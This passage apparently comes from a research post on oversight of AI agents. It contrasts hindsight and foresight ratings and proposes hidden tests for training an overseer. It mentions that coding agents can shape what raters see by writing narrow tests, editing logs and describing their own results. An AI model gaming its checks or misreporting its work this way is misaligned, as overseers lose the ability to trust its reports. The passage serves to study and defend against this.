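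Hindsight is most useful when the agent can't alter what the rater will see, as in the television example. Coding agents often can, since they write tests, edit logs and describe their own results. For them, a developer could use hidden tests to train the overseer rather than to score individual runs. If the hidden tests show that agents tend to write poor code after writing a narrow set of their own tests, the overseer can give such sets a lower foresight rating next time, before the agent writes any code to pass them.
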